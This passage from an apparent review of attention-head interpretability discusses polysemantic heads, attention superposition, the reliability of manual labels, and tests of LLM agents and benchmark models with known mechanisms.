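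The survey also revealed a difference between two induction heads in layer 5. The first needs at least two matching tokens. Its induction score was below 0.3 when only one token matched and above 0.7 for longer matches, while the second scored 0.7 with a single match. When the researchers replaced the earlier of the last two matching tokens in ordinary text with longer matches, the first head's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but the second still scored 0.43. The usual test with repeated random tokens would miss this difference.

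Close study can also show that apparently separate behaviours are the same behaviour. *Copy Suppression* examined a head in GPT-2 small that earlier studies of narrow tasks had described only as favouring the wrong answer. Across the training text, the head's main role is to make a token less likely when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. This rule explained 76.9% of the head's effect.

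Hayes and colleagues' programs cover the same 144 heads as the survey. Their good average fit may come largely from attention sinks, whereas the survey covers what a head writes when it does something else, so the fit does not contradict the finding that most heads have several roles. Comparing the two descriptions of each head would take little work and would measure how far an automatic label agrees with a human one, although the survey itself relied on automatically learned features.

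Heads in newer models also have several uses. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found heads in EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 that served different relations between tokens in different translation tasks. Some heads attended strongly between tokens with a particular relation, but changing that attention did not affect accuracy.

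### One behaviour spread over several heads

Labelling each head separately also fails if a behaviour is spread across several heads, a possibility called attention superposition. Suppose four heads each place 0.1 of their attention on the same token and together copy enough from it to change the prediction. A template detector with a cut-off of 0.3 would miss all four, and a person studying just one of them might dismiss the 0.1 as noise.

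Jermyn and colleagues looked for signs of this in an 18-layer model. They trained a network to reproduce an attention layer's output using 100,000 features, each of which moved information along its own weighted mixture of the heads' attention maps. When they restricted each feature to a single head's map, the network needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

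They describe this as a moderate update towards attention superposition. The evidence is indirect, because mixing maps gives a network more freedom, which could help even if every head were understandable on its own. In HeadVis, published later, Luger and colleagues are more cautious. They suspect that some behaviours are spread over heads but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They would count a behaviour as an example if it were hard to interpret in any single head but became clear when several were viewed together.

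In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into sums of simple parts, rather than treating heads as units. They trained the parts so that only a few were needed on any input and the output stayed roughly unchanged when the others were removed, even in combinations chosen to do the most damage. The resulting parts of the attention weights usually spanned several heads, including those responsible for attending to the previous token.

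This is evidence that heads and behaviours do not correspond one to one. It may not meet Luger and colleagues' standard, because a model with several ordinary previous-token heads could also have parts that span them, even though each head would still be understandable on its own.

### Information that an earlier head has moved

Even a correct list of the tokens a head attends to can be misleading, because a token's vector may contain information from elsewhere in the text. In one example for the odd-one-out head, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" gave 0.87 of its attention to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", although nothing about the word "a" explains this.

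The text was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. In the feature breakdown, the strongest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". Luger and colleagues then searched for heads that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer that wrote Zambian features at "a". The later head was therefore attending from "Ivory", which did not fit the text, to a token that carried information about Zambia.

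Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, reduced it to 0.10. For the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27. This supports the explanation, but 0.27 is less than a third of the original weight, so something about Ivory Coast in particular must also matter.

A method that uses only attention maps and tokens could not have found this. It would record attention to a common word and might treat it as noise. Induction heads pose a simpler version of the same problem, because they match information that a previous-token head has copied. The label "induction head" is unusually informative because researchers happened to understand these heads early.

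### Should manual analysis be the standard?

Researchers often judge automatic methods by whether they reproduce human findings. That makes sense only if those findings are reliable, and there are several reasons to doubt that they are.

Manual studies are selective. Luger and colleagues chose the line-width head for their case study because its behaviours separated cleanly, so the case study cannot show how often heads can be understood this well. HeadVis also encourages users to start with heads that have extreme values on some measure. Four heads chosen this way are good evidence that automatic labels can fail, but they cannot show how often this happens.

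The examples are also selective, so a researcher who looks at a head's strongest attention may miss a weaker but more common behaviour. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) warns that methods based on chosen examples can lead to illusory conclusions, and that a mechanism identified on one dataset may behave differently on another. The answer selection head, for example, got its name from a task that is rare in ordinary text.

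Attention maps can mislead people in the same way they mislead algorithms. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a small transformer can learn to process nested brackets even when the attention in a single layer is almost random. Someone who studied one head in such a layer could describe its map accurately and still learn little about how the network works.

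Analysts rarely test whether another person would reach the same conclusion. One person judged all 144 heads in the GPT-2 survey, and Luger and colleagues report no measure of agreement. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two annotators each label 82% of heads as having several roles, they would agree on about 70% of heads (0.82² + 0.18²) even if they assigned the labels at random. Agreement on 85% would therefore give a kappa of only about 0.5.

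In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 repeat six earlier studies and found problems with the published labels. Each study had identified the parts of a model involved in a task, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and described what they did. Claude received a list of these parts and designed its own experiments, averaging 14 tool calls for each part. Its descriptions agreed fairly well with the published ones, but no better overall than those it produced by interpreting a fixed set of results in one step.

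Some of the disagreements were not due to errors by Claude. For example, an earlier study had labeled a head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but Claude's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 samples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, below the 90% that Voita and colleagues had required to call a head positional. The original label may still have been right for the task in which the earlier study found the head, but it does not describe the head in general.

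Agreement can also mislead, because a language model may have read the published answer. Claude could list the heads involved in GPT-2 small's name-completion task and their functions without running any experiments. To test how much it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of shuffled data into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the data was shuffled. Claude therefore needed the results to some extent, but memory may have helped it when they were only partly corrupted.

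Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that does not use human descriptions as the answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the QK circuits and the OV circuits of each pair of heads separately, and defined the distance between the heads as the average change in the output. They then used silhouette scores to measure how well different groupings fitted these distances:

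| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Claude's groups, average | Claude's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Name completion, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups scored better than random ones on all five tasks, and better than Claude's average. Claude's best run beat the experts on three tasks, but it had an advantage because it was the best of 15. The experts' scores were still low, and close to zero for coloured objects.

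Part of the experts' advantage may come from the distance between layers. Heads with the same published function are often in nearby layers. Swapping weights between distant layers may do damage even if the heads have similar functions, because their inputs differ. Comparing the experts' groups with random groups drawn from the same layers would control for this.

Manual analysis is most trustworthy when it ends by testing a prediction that could have failed, as with the 185 sentences about cities, the test of different years and the removal of heads on two unrelated tasks. A name that a person or an automated method assigns after looking at a few examples has not been tested in this way. Comparing tested descriptions with untested ones is therefore more useful than comparing human descriptions with automatic ones.

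### Models whose heads are known in advance

Researchers could avoid relying on human judgement by testing their methods on models whose mechanisms they already know. *Tracr* (2023) produces such models by compiling programs written in RASP, the language that Huang and colleagues used, into transformers. Compiled weights are unlike trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) trains transformers to follow known programs while keeping their weights and internal activity close to those of ordinary models. It is designed to test methods that search for the parts of a model involved in a task.

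In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of these models to test explanations. The models contain 163 relevant components, of which 43 are in attention layers and 120 are feed-forward layers. Language models received a list of the components, ran experiments on them and assigned each component one of five role tags, such as "aggregator" for a component that combines information from several tokens. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right tag 79% of the time.

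A simple guess would come fairly close. The tag "aggregator" applies to 32 components and "router" to 11, which together match the number of attention components, 43. If those tags cover exactly the attention components, tagging all of them as aggregators and every feed-forward layer with its most common tag would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. The written descriptions were a harder test, and the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. Two people who graded a sample of these descriptions agreed with a kappa of 0.83, but they were comparing descriptions with a known answer, which is easier than independently working out what a head does.

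Khan and colleagues also had three language models describe ten components that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model, uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini had written the best descriptions of the constructed models, but here it often mistook signals that merely accompanied the right answer for causes of it.

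Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for pattern discovery, in which a method would scan every head without being told which ones matter and have to recover the behaviours built into them. The models Khan and colleagues used would be a limited starting point, because they average about two relevant components each, which leaves few heads to group, and every component has a single role tag. Testing whether a method can recognise a polysemantic head, or a behaviour spread over several heads, would require models built to contain them.
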